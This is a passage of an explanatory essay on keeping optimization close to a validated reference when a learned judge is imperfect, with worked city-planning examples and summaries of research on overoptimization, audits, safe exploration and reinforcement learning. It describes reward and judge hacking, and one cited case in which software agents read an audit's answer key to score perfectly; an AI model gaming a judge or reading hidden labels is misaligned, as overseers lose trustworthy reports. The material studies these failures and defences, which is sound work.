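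The two penalties do worse because their guarantees have to hold for any spread of scores. With the even spread in this example, the KL penalty's largest ratio is only 3.2. A developer who has scored a large sample of reference plans can estimate the actual ratio and lower β. Here β = 0.05 would raise the largest ratio to 20 and the average value to 0.95.

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, automate this choice. They start from a safe reference, a sample of its actions with known losses, and an optimized policy that may have had any kind of training. The method then works as follows:

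1. Limit the optimized policy's density ratios to a cap b and rescale the probabilities to add up to 1.
2. Estimate the loss of this capped policy by weighting each sampled action by its density ratio. Add one imaginary action that has the largest possible weight and the worst possible loss.
3. Begin with a very small b, which reproduces the reference, and raise it until the estimate exceeds the tolerated loss. Use the last b that passed.

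Prinster and colleagues point out that estimating the risk of many policies and picking the least conservative one that looks safe favors policies whose risk the sample happens to understate. Their procedure accounts for this selection and keeps the average loss within the tolerance, apart from a term that depends on how much b would change if one sampled action were different.

Suppose losses run from 0 to 1, the tolerance is 0.05, and a panel has found no loss in 1,000 reference plans. The imaginary plan's share of the total weight is about b/(1,000 + b), which stays within 0.05 for b up to about 53. If a single loss could reach 1,000,000 and the tolerance were 1, even the reference would pass the test only with about a million audited plans. The guarantee holds on average over many situations, so it does not certify any particular plan.

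In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences for a simulated biomolecule design task. Without the cap, more than 80 percent of its proposals were soon infeasible. Moderate caps limited this share and led to slightly better designs, probably because the system wasted fewer tests.

### Starting from the judge's measured error

If panels have measured the judge's error ε on reference plans, theory gives starting values for n and β. Huang and colleagues bound the loss of best-of-n by C/n + √(n × ε²), which is smallest at n = (2C/ε)^(2/3), apart from constants and logarithms. With C = 16, n is about 217 for ε = 0.01 and about 47 for ε = 0.1. The matching chi-squared settings, β = ε/√C, are 0.0025 and 0.025. These numbers are rough because C for the hoped-for plans is a guess.

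The best strength may also vary from one request to the next. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts it according to how the judge's scores for each prompt are distributed near the maximum. If only a few candidates score close to the maximum, the method weights scores almost as steeply as a KL penalty does, to avoid missing a rare good answer. If many do, it moves toward the gentler chi-squared weighting. It outperformed fixed rules across a range of mathematics, multiple-choice and human-preference tests. However, the distribution of scores doesn't show which ones are wrong. Many proposals for a city could score highly because the city has many good options or because the judge overrates a common style of proposal.

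### Tuning with a held-out audit

The most direct way to set the strength is to compare the judge's scores on plans kept out of its training with better verdicts from people or a slower, more reliable process. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, by Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, gives a method for this. They call the point at which further optimization starts to lower true reward the hacking threshold. They prove that for best-of-n, and for a broad class of similar methods, average true reward changes direction at most once as the strength increases. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Once it has risen and begun to fall, it will not rise again.

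Their tuning method, HedgeTune, needs one set of outputs that have both a judge's score and a true score:

1. Replace each judge score by its rank u, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest.
2. Use the density ratio n × uⁿ⁻¹ to calculate the average true score that best-of-n would achieve for any n, without drawing new samples.
3. Find the n at which this average stops rising.

Suppose the judge is right about the plans it ranks in the bottom 99 percent, whose values run evenly from 0 to 0.99, but the plans it ranks in the top 1 percent are worthless. The average value of the plan that best-of-n picks is then n/(n + 1) × 0.99ⁿ⁺¹. This is 0.49 for n = 1, 0.81 for n = 10, 0.59 for n = 50 and 0.36 for n = 100. The average peaks at n = 9 or 10, and HedgeTune would find this peak from the audit.

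Khalaf and colleagues also propose Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of samples and returns the best. With evenly distributed scores, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the same average score, so tuning it is almost the same as tuning β in a KL penalty. In an experiment with a judge that misranked its top answers, the tuned softer version of best-of-n gained about 10 percent in true reward over the plain version from around 50 samples upward, even when only the top 5 percent were misranked. They also trained small judges on another model's preferences, with a quarter of the labels wrong in some runs. Tuning found the peak in true reward when there was one, and when the judge's scores always conflicted with the true reward, the best setting was the reference itself.

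The result depends on having true scores for the top-ranked outputs. In the example above, a random audit of 100 plans has a 37 percent chance of including none from the worthless top 1 percent, in which case auditors would conclude that n can grow without limit. They should therefore sample the highest-scoring plans much more heavily than the rest, and correct for the uneven sampling when they compute averages.

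### Warning signs during the search

A rising score from the judge is not evidence of progress unless audited value rises too. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models to score well with a cheap judge that marked answers against a list of criteria. Every 20 training steps, they used a stronger judge, at 20 times the cost per token, to mark answers to a separate set of questions. On medical questions, both scores rose until about step 240. The stronger judge's score then fell from its peak of 31 percent, while the training judge's score kept climbing to 72 percent. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak.

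Yang and colleagues advise watching whether the two curves diverge, not how large the gap is. A judge that always scores 20 points too high creates a large gap, but it can't make one curve fall while the other rises. Their test still assumes that the stronger judge's errors stay the same as the answers change, so they also checked which criteria the weaker judge wrongly marked as met.

Audited value can also stall for reasons unrelated to the judge. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on school mathematics without a KL penalty, using language models as judges. One judge's acceptance rate for the smaller model's test answers rose from 57 to 91 percent, while accuracy fell from 33 to 25 percent. Wang then repeated the training with the correct answers as the reward. The larger model gained 5 percentage points, so the judge had caused its earlier lack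 of progress. The smaller model still showed no clear gain, so a stall in its accuracy would not by itself have been evidence of a problem with the judge.

The accepted errors were often hard to spot. In one answer, every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. Within a model family, larger judges accepted fewer wrong answers, but the largest Qwen judge still accepted about half of them by the end. Auditors of city plans should expect subtle flaws like these, such as one wrong cost estimate in an otherwise sound proposal, as well as obvious nonsense.

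Another warning sign is that the outputs become more alike. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) explains that scores for single outputs can't detect this, because each output may look good on its own. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, the share of valid outputs approached 100 percent for all eight starting models, while their variety shrank almost to nothing. Late in Yang and colleagues' unmodified runs, answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists. Some narrowing is normal, and how much to expect depends on the limit. If the reference contains 1,000 equally likely kinds of plan, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 should return about 10 kinds. If it returns only one, either the sample was too small or something has gone wrong.

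Developers can also check the density ratios directly if the models report probabilities. In the example at the start, with a KL penalty and S = 2, the divergence is only 3.1 nats, less than for best-of-100. But C is about 32,600, and nearly all of it comes from the bad plan. Sorting the returned plans by density ratio would put that plan at the top, where a person could inspect it. A high C also weakens any audit based on reference plans. After reweighting to match the search, 1,000 audited plans carry only about as much information as 1,000/C plans drawn from the search, or 10 plans at C = 100.

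### How an audit set becomes a target

An audit set gives an unbiased estimate the first time developers use it. If they then adjust β, the judge's instructions or the stopping point and check again on the same plans, they start to favor settings that happen to suit those plans. Suppose 20 settings are equally good, and the audit estimates the value of each with an independent standard error of 0.03. The highest estimate will be about 0.056 too high on average, by chance alone.

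*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a case from software agents in which developers tuned a judge's instructions on 15 code directories until it agreed with human labels 80 percent of the time. On the full set of 54 repositories, the same instructions reached 51.9 percent. The agents also got around the audit by reading the answer key, and those runs all scored 100 percent. A sudden perfect score is therefore a reason to check whether the search has access to the labels.

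Data-science competitions have the same problem. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) reports that entrants who repeatedly submit models to the same hidden test set often score significantly worse on a second set that the organizers use only once. The entrants never see the test data, but the scores alone give them enough information to overfit to it.

The safest remedy is to draw new plans from the search for each audit and keep a final set that developers use only once. This is slow when a panel needs several days to produce each label. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes a faster option, an algorithm that controls what developers learn from each check so that they can safely reuse the same set many times. It draws on differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any released result depends on a single record.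 But according to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of bad hypotheses such a set can handle grows only with the square of its size. For 100 audited plans, that is on the order of 10,000, which an automated search could reach in an afternoon.

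## Extending the validated region in steps

The limits described so far keep a search near one fixed reference distribution. Evaluators who want to go further can move the reference a little at a time and check the judge again after each move. This lets them reach much less familiar plans with a manageable number of checks, but only if people can still recognize a bad plan.

### The cycle

One round works as follows:

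1. Start from a reference distribution on which panels have measured the judge's error.
2. Run the search under a tight limit. A quantilizer with q = 0.5, for example, makes no plan more than twice as likely.
3. Draw a new sample of plans from the result and have informed panels judge them.
4. Retrain the judge on some of the new verdicts and measure its error on the rest.
5. If the error and the share of bad plans are low enough, make the new distribution the reference and begin again. Otherwise, keep the old reference.

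Without the fresh verdicts, repeated small steps achieve no more than a single large one. Ten rounds at q = 0.5 with the same judge keep the top half of the top half, and so on, which is the same as one quantilizer with q = 1/1,024. Updates with a KL penalty also compound if the reference is refreshed each round. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) studies this kind of training. With rewards of 0 and 1, each exact update multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β). At β = 0.5, that is a factor of 7.4 per round and about 485 million over ten rounds. The same factor applies to every wrong answer the judge approves.

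Rechecking the judge after each doubling changes the error bound, √(C × ε²). Suppose the judge's root-mean-square error ε is 0.1 on the first reference. After ten unchecked doublings, C can reach 1,024 and the bound is 3.2, more than three times the width of a scale from 0 to 1. If panels instead remeasure the error after each doubling and find 0.1 again, the bound for the next doubling is only 0.14. If they find 0.3, it is 0.42, and the evaluators have good reason to stop.

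*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports such a measurement. The experimenters trained a small language model against a judge and compared the judge's reward with the truth on all 25,600 answers the model produced in a run. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the model's true accuracy for all 100 training steps, so this judge continued to underestimate accuracy slightly as the answers changed. These checks took no extra work because the experimenters had an answer key, whereas a panel would have to judge every city plan.

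A large test on old plans can't replace fresh checks. Raychev and colleagues point out that how a wrong label affects training depends on which pair of answers it concerns, so two judges with the same average accuracy can push a model in different directions. The pairs that matter come from the current model, not from the original test set. They suggest this may be why accuracy predicted a judge's usefulness so poorly in their experiments, but they did not measure the effect.

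### How many plans to check

If a share f of plans are failures, the chance that n randomly drawn plans include none is (1 − f)ⁿ. For f = 1 percent and n = 300, this is 4.9 percent. So if panels find no failures in 300 plans, evaluators can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. Doubling the density ratios again can then raise the failure rate to at most 2 percent. If 300 plans from the new distribution also contain no failures, the limit returns to 1 percent and the next doubling can begin.

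Ten such steps take 3,000 verdicts. To allow the same total jump in one step, with the same 2 percent limit at the end, evaluators would have to show that the original failure rate was below 0.002 percent, which takes about 153,000 plans without a failure. Stepwise checking needs fewer verdicts because evaluators check the kinds of plans the search will reach next instead of a much larger number of ordinary ones.

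The figure of 3,000 is slightly too low, because each of the ten checks has up to a 5 percent chance of passing a distribution it should reject. To keep the total chance of such a mistake at 5 percent, evaluators can hold each check to 0.5 percent, which takes 528 plans per round.

A rule that allows no failures also stops many harmless steps. If the true failure rate is 0.2 percent, 300 plans will include at least one failure 45 percent of the time. Allowing one failure while keeping the 1 percent limit requires 473 plans but lowers the chance of stopping to 24 percent.

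Very rare disasters can escape all of these checks. Suppose a catastrophic plan starts with a probability of one in a million, the judge always ranks it at the top, and panels check 300 plans after each of ten doublings. The plan would appear an average of 0.61 times among the 3,000 checked plans, so there is a 54 percent chance that no panel sees it. After the tenth doubling, it turns up about once in every 1,000 draws. Showing that such a plan was rarer than one in a million would again take about three million verdicts. Stepwise checking tends to expose an overrated plan only after the search has made it fairly common. This may be acceptable for a wasteful road scheme, but a plan that could destroy the city needs a separate safeguard.

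### Judges retrained in rounds

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) traces this approach to 2022 work by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic. They had found their reward model unreliable among high-scoring answers, where they had little data. In each round, they collected new comparisons, retrained the reward model, and trained the policy again from the same starting model.

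Wolf and colleagues tested the method over four rounds with a 410-million-parameter language model. In each round, the latest version of the model wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter "gold" model chose the better answer in each pair. A proxy judge with 70 or 160 million parameters learned from these choices. The language model then trained against the proxy for 6,000 steps with a very weak KL penalty.

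In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats, and it fell below zero. When each round restarted from the original model, the score in the fourth round stayed positive even at high divergences. The gains leveled off after about three rounds, and every design still showed some overoptimization after four.

The judge's training data and the search's starting point made the most difference. Judges did best when trained on comparisons from all rounds so far, rather than only the latest ones or a sample of fixed size. Averaging judges from different rounds helped little, although it helped larger judges more. The search did best when it restarted from the original model each round. When it continued from the latest policy, it overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth.

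This result points to a risk in the last step of the cycle. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) explains that if noisy preferences have already distorted a policy, making it the next reference carries the distortion into the next round, where it may grow. Evaluators can reduce this risk by keeping every verdict, adding new ones each round, and restarting the search from the original reference with the improved judge. Wolf and colleagues note that restarting also limits how far the search can get.

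Their experiment let each search run well past the point of overoptimization, so it tested repair after large jumps more than a series of small steps. Its gold model also applied the same standard in every round, which people may not do. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) reports a test in which repeated retraining curbed a bias that earlier training had amplified, but lowered answer quality.

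*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports on a commercial chatbot whose developers retrained its judge on successive batches of people's preferences. From the September to the December 2024 version, the judge's accuracy on the combined data rose from 65.2 to 74.6 percent for one kind of conversation data and from 57.3 to 65.0 percent for another. Each new batch improved the judge's accuracy most on that batch and little on earlier ones. For a judge of city plans, this suggests that old verdicts may not substitute for new ones, even when the plans change only gradually.

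### Growing a safe set from a known start

Sampling limits the average failure rate but can't show that any particular plan is safe. In *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) obtain a safety guarantee for every plan the search tries by assuming that similar plans have similar values. Their algorithm, SafeOpt, starts with at least one plan known to be safe, meaning its value is at least a threshold h. It also needs a measure of the distance d between plans and a number L, the most that value can change per unit of distance.

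Each trial gives a noisy measurement of a plan's value. From these measurements, the algorithm calculates a lower confidence bound ℓ(y) for each plan y. A new plan y′ joins the safe set if some plan y already in the set satisfies

ℓ(y) − L × d(y, y′) ≥ h.

Suppose a city wants to close streets to cars while keeping the value of its plan at or above 0.50. Each extra percentage point of closed streets changes the value by at most 0.02, and the city knows that closing 10 percent is safe.

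| Streets closed in the trial | Lower bound on value | Safe to try next |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.66 | up to 18% |
| 18% | 0.72 | up to 29% |
| 29% | 0.54 | up to 31% |
| 31% | 0.50 | nothing further |

If closing 60 percent would be worth 0.8 but closing 40 percent would be worth only 0.4, the city will never reach the 60 percent plan, because every path to it passes through unsafe plans.

SafeOpt chooses each trial from two groups of safe plans, those that might be the best and those whose results might enlarge the safe set, and always tries the plan whose value is most uncertain. Sui and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every plan it tries is safe, and that it eventually finds a plan almost as good as the best one it can safely reach. The number of trials this takes grows with the size of the reachable set and the precision required.

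SafeOpt was tested on film ratings and on recordings of how muscles responded to electrical stimulation in rats with spinal cord injuries. It made unsafe choices very rarely, while a standard method without the safety rule soon made some. On artificial problems, though, the standard method found better solutions because it could cross unsafe areas.

*GoSafe* (2021) reaches separate safe regions by monitoring a robot during each trial and switching to a safe backup policy if danger is imminent. A city could do the same with a temporary street closure that it can reverse within a day, but not with a demolition.

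### When the smoothness assumption fails

SafeOpt's guarantee depends on confidence bounds that require an upper limit on the complexity of the unknown value function, and users seldom know this limit. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, argue that engineers currently have no reliable way to derive it from what they know about a system. Most implementations instead use a fixed margin, often two standard deviations, which gives up the theoretical guarantee. In simulations, both this shortcut and a wrong complexity limit led to unsafe trials. If the limit is set very high, the safe set may stop growing, according to the fuller study, *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024).

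Fiedler and colleagues propose relying only on L and a limit on measurement noise. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) argues in response that L is about as hard to estimate as the complexity limit, and estimates the complexity limit from data instead. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) reports that most practical applications still use a fixed margin, which may produce cautious behavior even without a valid guarantee. In *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026), a variant of SafeOpt falls back on standard care when a new option looks too risky. The equivalent for a city would be to keep its existing plan. The variant kept violations below a chosen rate in tests on film ratings and chemical reactions.

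For plans written in words, the assumption that ratings change by at most L per unit of distance is doubtful. In Schröder and colleagues' moral scenarios, changing "wrongfully" to "rightfully" in a description of convicted prisoners moved people's average rating from 2.60 to −1.35. If a one-word change counts as a distance of 1, L must be at least 3.95. With a safety threshold of 0, a scenario would then need a rating of at least 3.95 before a one-word variant of it could be certified as safe. The scale ends at 4, so almost no scenario would qualify.

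Evaluators can measure the distance between plans by what the plans do, so that repairing a flood barrier and removing it are far apart. This requires people to know in advance which differences matter. Evaluators can also test pairs of plans that differ in a single important detail, and require separate verdicts wherever the panels' ratings differ sharply. Calculations from random samples use only the number of failures, so they don't need to assume that similar plans get similar ratings. They still allow some failures among the plans that nobody checked.

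### Letting a mentor go first

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter's 2020 paper, gives a formal model in which a person takes the first step into new territory. The agent holds many possible models of the world, each with a weight that reflects how well it has predicted events so far. It acts as follows:

1. Keep the most probable models until their combined weight exceeds a fraction κ, such as 95 percent.
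2. For each policy, find the lowest expected reward under any of these models, and select the policy for which this worst case is best.
3. Draw one model of the world and one of the mentor at random, in proportion to their weights, and calculate how much reward the mentor would get. If this exceeds the agent's own worst case by a random margin, or if that worst case is zero, let the mentor act.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's chance of deferring to the mentor falls toward zero as the agent comes to match the mentor. The agent can also do better than the mentor. For example, if a mentor picks heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads earns twice as much, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

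Their safety theorem covers a broad class of events that have never happened. For any such event E, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not be the first to cause it. The proof uses a twin of the true world model that makes the same predictions until E occurs and then predicts zero reward forever. Both models fit past data equally well, so the twin's weight stays a fixed fraction c of the true model's. If κ is high enough, the twin stays among the models the agent considers. The worst-case reward for causing E is then zero, so the agent does something else or defers.

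The chance that this protection fails is at most (1 − κ)/(c × w), where w is the starting weight of the true model. With c = 0.001 and w = 0.01, κ must be 0.9999995 to lower this bound to 5 percent. The agent needs no description of the disaster, but its list of models must include the true one, and no computer could run the agent in a realistic world. The performance results also put no limit on how long the agent takes to reach the promised performance. Cohen and Hutter explain that no general limit on losses is possible when a single early mistake can trap an agent permanently.

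In this model, the mentor extends the validated region by doing new things, and the agent can then build on those precedents. The theorem covers beneficial events as well as disasters, so the agent would also tend to leave it to the mentor to try a promising but unprecedented kind of city. The theorem offers no protection if the mentor causes a disaster.

### Harms that appear late

A panel reading a plan can judge only the forecast, because only people who live with the results can judge the outcome. A new motorway may take 20 years to hollow out a neighborhood, so ten rounds of validation that each waited that long would take 200 years.

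If evaluators check sooner, they will miss failures. Suppose they wait two years, and only a tenth of all failures show by then. If they see no failures in 300 plans, the visible failure rate is at most about 1 percent, but the total rate could still be 10 percent, and the next doubling could raise it to 20 percent.

Long records from other cities help assess plans that resemble older ones. For newer ideas, a city can try a temporary or small version first, though some effects appear only at full scale or after people have come to expect the change to last. SafeOpt assumes that one trial doesn't affect the next, but demolishing a district changes the conditions for later trials. Sui and colleagues contrast SafeOpt with earlier work on tasks with changing states, which allows only policies that can recover from any state they visit. That rule fits city planning better, but sometimes no policy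 satisfies it, and the method isn't guaranteed to find the best one. A simpler rule is to require much stronger evidence for any plan the city could not undo, even if that means waiting.

### When familiar concepts come apart

Suppose every park in the familiar plans has trees, free entry and neighbors who meet there. The judge learns that parks are good, but the verdicts don't show which feature makes them good. If a park's value is a weighted sum of the three features, with weights that add up to 1, any set of weights fits the old verdicts equally well. If the search then proposes a members-only forest where people rarely meet, its value could be anywhere from 0 to 1, depending on the weight given to trees.

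AI safety researchers call this model splintering. A concept that worked in familiar cases splits into parts as the cases become more varied, and several natural ways of extending the old values give conflicting answers about the new cases. Concepts such as honor have already split this way, and happiness may too if technology separates pleasure from friendship, health and a sense of purpose.

Splintering can show evaluators when to be cautious, which a fixed q or β does not. They could train several judges that fit the familiar verdicts equally well but rely on different features, then send a plan to a panel whenever the judges' scores diverge. Like any ensemble, this method misses whatever all the judges ignore, such as entry fees.

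Small steps can hide a difference that a direct comparison with the original plans would show. Suppose the records in one round mention trees but not entry fees, so the judge approves some forests that charge admission, and the panel accepts them. The next round's records include fees, but judging by the plans already accepted, trees seem to be what matters. No one has asked whether people also valued the free entry in the original plans. Evaluators should therefore compare each new kind of plan with the first reference as well as the latest one.

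A panel can settle some of these questions quickly, because people know what they valued about parks. People themselves disagree about other plans, such as the city whose residents alter their desires so that they no longer want privacy. For these plans, evaluators can use the lowest value that any reasonable extension gives, or leave them outside the region until people have worked out what they think.

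### Checkers who lose track or change their minds

As plans become stranger, panels may fail to notice what is wrong with them. If a panel recognizes only half of all failures, finding none in 300 plans puts an upper bound of 2 percent on the failure rate, instead of 1 percent. If it recognizes only a tenth, the bound is 10 percent.

Evaluators can estimate this share by hiding known flaws in some of the plans. If a panel finds 45 of 50 planted flaws in the first round but only 20 of 50 in the sixth, the plans have become too hard for it to check. The evaluators should then stop extending the region until panels have better explanations, more time or more expert help. However, people can plant only flaws they have thought of. Cohen and Hutter describe a related risk for systems that rely on a person to intervene. The person may not recognize a series of actions that leads to disaster, even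 one too complicated for them ever to carry out by accident.

A panel's standards can also shift. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) notes that users' preferences may drift toward a model's existing habits, and that developers who keep retraining on those preferences could strengthen the habits. Repeated training rarely amplified a model's traits in one of the paper's settings, but that result is about the models, not the people who judge them.

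Ordinary checks don't detect this kind of drift, because the judge learns from the same panels that evaluators use to test it. Suppose panels rate glass towers 0.03 points higher in each round, and the judge is retrained to match. Each check finds an error of about 0.03, but after ten rounds both the judge and the panel rate towers 0.3 points higher than the first panel would have.

One defense is to keep the instructions constant. *CharacterFlywheel* changed its instructions as little as possible and credits this for the consistency of its data over time. But people can apply the same instructions differently, so evaluators should also mix some plans from the first round into every later one, without telling the panel which they are. If the average rating of these old plans moves from 0.60 to 0.68, the change comes from the panel, because the plans are the same. Ratings from new panel members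 provide another comparison.

Standards sometimes change for good reason. Residents who have lived with a tram line may have learned something the first panel didn't know. To tell learning from habituation, evaluators can show both panels' reasons to people who have seen neither set of plans. If these people side with the later panel, the change is more likely to reflect learning. This test becomes harder to run once the accepted plans have been built and everyone in the city is used to them.

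## What is lost by refusing unfamiliar plans

A limit on optimization can deprive a city of good plans in three ways. The reference distribution may never produce a good plan, the limit may hold back one that it does produce, or the city may wait years while evaluators extend the validated region far enough to accept a good plan. Loosening the limit helps only in the second case. Plans that the reference distribution never produces have to come from another source, and only faster checking shortens the wait.

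### Absent, held back or late

Quantilizers, best-of-n and KL penalties return only plans to which the reference assigns some probability. A language model assigns some probability to almost any text, but a tiny probability is effectively zero. A search that drew a billion plans per second would take about 30 trillion years, on average, to draw a plan with a probability of 10⁻³⁰.

Suppose the reference proposes an excellent plan once in 10,000 draws, and the judge ranks it first. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 still returns it at most 1 percent of the time. Capping the scores protects a KL penalty against extreme errors, but it also gives a plan worth 10 the same score as a plan worth 1. In the earlier example, pessimism may also have kept the city from building its best project, the cable car. Better methods can recover only part of this loss, since Huang and colleagues' lower bound applies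 to every way of selecting plans with an imperfect judge. The loss can also be very large, as in Carey's case, where the hidden benefits have no upper limit.

Delay is the price of extending the region carefully, because residents go without the better plan while each round waits for results.

### Whether training finds what the starting model lacks

How much a search loses by starting from familiar plans depends on whether optimization can find solutions that the starting model almost never produces. The best evidence comes from tasks whose answers can be checked, such as mathematics and programming. The reward in these tasks is accurate, so any failure to find new solutions comes from the search.

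Researchers measure this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k tries. Pass@1 measures reliability, and pass@k for a large k measures how many problems the model can solve at all. If training only makes the starting model's existing solutions more common, the starting model should catch up with the trained one as k grows.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that, given enough attempts at each problem, the base model caught up with the trained model and usually overtook it in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The table shows one of their runs, in which they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems.

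| Training steps | Test problems solved in one try | Solved at least once in 256 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled one-try accuracy but slightly reduced the range of problems the model could solve. Yue and colleagues read the starting model's answers to 25 school mathematics problems that it rarely got right, and for 24 of them they found at least one answer with correct reasoning, so lucky guesses don't explain its results. Adding a weak KL penalty during training left one-try accuracy about the same but made pass@128 much lower, so it did not preserve the rare solutions. Training on worked solutions from a stronger model, however, expanded the range of problems the smaller model could solve.

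ProRL, a 2025 training method, seemed to show the opposite. Its developers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for an unusually long time with a KL penalty, periodically resetting the reference model, and reported that it found solutions the starting model did not find even with extensive sampling. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the second version of the ProRL model with the starting model on 3,404 questions, with at least 1,024 tries per question. Both models solved 2,388 questions, only the ProRL model solved another 48, and only the starting model solved another 175. Of the 48 questions that only the ProRL model solved, 39 were outside mathematics. On hard graph-coloring puzzles, training raised one-try accuracy from 12 to 96 percent, but with 2,048 tries both models solved every puzzle.

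ProRL's resets of its reference policy resemble extending a validated region step by step. But ProRL scores outputs against an answer key, so it avoids the risk of carrying a learned judge's errors into the next reference policy.

Controlled experiments help explain why the results differ. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, taught small models to solve problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations and then applied reinforcement learning. Training on problems of the same length raised pass@1 but not pass@128. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could occasionally solve, raised pass@128 on those problems and on problems with up to 20 operations. In another experiment, which changed the setting of the word problems, reinforcement learning transferred skills to the new setting when it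 made up 1 percent of the original training data, but not when it made up 0.1 percent or less.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, could check every step their model took. They trained it to rewrite strings of symbols one rule at a time, then gave it problems whose ordinary solutions were too long for its output limit. On the two hardest groups of problems, the starting model found no solution in 1,024 tries. After reinforcement learning, it could solve such problems reliably within 16 tries. It used new, valid shortcuts that combined several rules it could already apply into one step.

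A model that can perform every step of a task may still never learn to combine them. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain that GRPO, the usual algorithm, reinforces answers that score above the average for the same problem. If every answer fails, none scores above the average, and the model learns nothing from that problem. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, found that models that reliably performed every step could fail to improve when no complete solution appeared during training. A modest number of complete examples was enough for reinforcement learning to start working.

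Cai and colleagues used the same remedy on ordinary language models. In each of three rounds, they found the problems the model never or rarely solved in 256 tries, gave it a teacher's worked solutions to 20 of them, and resumed reinforcement learning. This raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

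Some recent systems have made larger gains without this kind of help. *AuXSpec* (2026) reports on a 27-billion-parameter model that writes formal specifications for computer programs. Out of about 300 problems, reinforcement learning enabled it to solve 33 that its starting model did not solve in 256 tries, and it failed only 1 that the starting model had solved. The starting model was still catching up at 256 tries, so it might have solved some of the 33 with more. *KARL* (2026) reports that an agent trained to search documents solved some questions that its starting model had failed in all 16 tries, but 16 tries are too few to show that the starting model couldn't solve them.

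Staying close to the reference can also preserve good plans. According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), ordinary training loses rare correct solutions because they seldom appear in the small samples it learns from. Keeping the model near its starting distribution on problems where correct answers were rare, and training freely on the rest, preserved those solutions. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) let a starting model write about 96 percent of each answer and used the trained model's choices for the rest. On 120 competition problems, this combination achieved 90.5 percent of the trained model's gain in one-try accuracy. With 256 tries, it solved 67.5 percent of the problems, compared with 61.4 percent for the trained model alone.

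For city plans, these results suggest that a search can find new combinations of known measures, such as a tram line funded by a tax on the land it makes more valuable, if the reference occasionally produces something similar. The search is much less likely to find a kind of measure that has no precedent in the reference. Architects, residents or another model would have to supply the first examples of it, and panels would have to judge them before the search could safely build on them.

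### A checker that works on strange proofs

An example from mathematics shows what a search can find when it doesn't have to stay near familiar answers. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, it is NP-hard to find even slightly better approximate solutions than a standard method gives, so a fast algorithm for doing so probably doesn't exist. In first reactions quoted in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked toward a proof for many years, said OpenAI's paper was almost impossible to read without AI help and called its central construction a "completely new bizarre code".

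*The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, with a version of the proof in 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. That is far more than any panel could read, but people can rely on the proof before they understand it. Lean applies the same rules to every proof, so it is as reliable on strange proofs as on familiar ones.

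When a proof checker or an answer key verifies the results, a search can safely move any distance from familiar examples. No known value judge allows this, because a judge learns from examples of what people approved, and nobody has written down rules that settle whether people would approve of a plan after ideal reflection. In mathematics, people only have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, which is usually much easier than checking the proof. For a city plan, specifying what would count as success is most of the problem.

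Keeping the search close to the proofs mathematicians usually write would probably have excluded this one. That might only have delayed the result. Moshkovitz still thinks there may be a proof based on a more natural code, which the narrower search might have found.

A program can reliably check some parts of a city plan, such as whether the budget adds up or a bridge design meets a load limit, however unusual the plan is. Evaluators can apply these checks to every plan and limit unfamiliarity only in the parts that depend on the judge.

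### Wrongs in familiar practice

Another objection to staying near familiar plans is that familiar practice includes serious moral wrongs. Planners in many American cities once treated racial segregation as normal and built motorways through neighborhoods whose residents had little say. Suppose evaluators had built a reference from the plans of that period, and only one plan in 10,000 treated all residents as equals. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would have returned such a plan at most 1 percent of the time, even if the judge had ranked it first.

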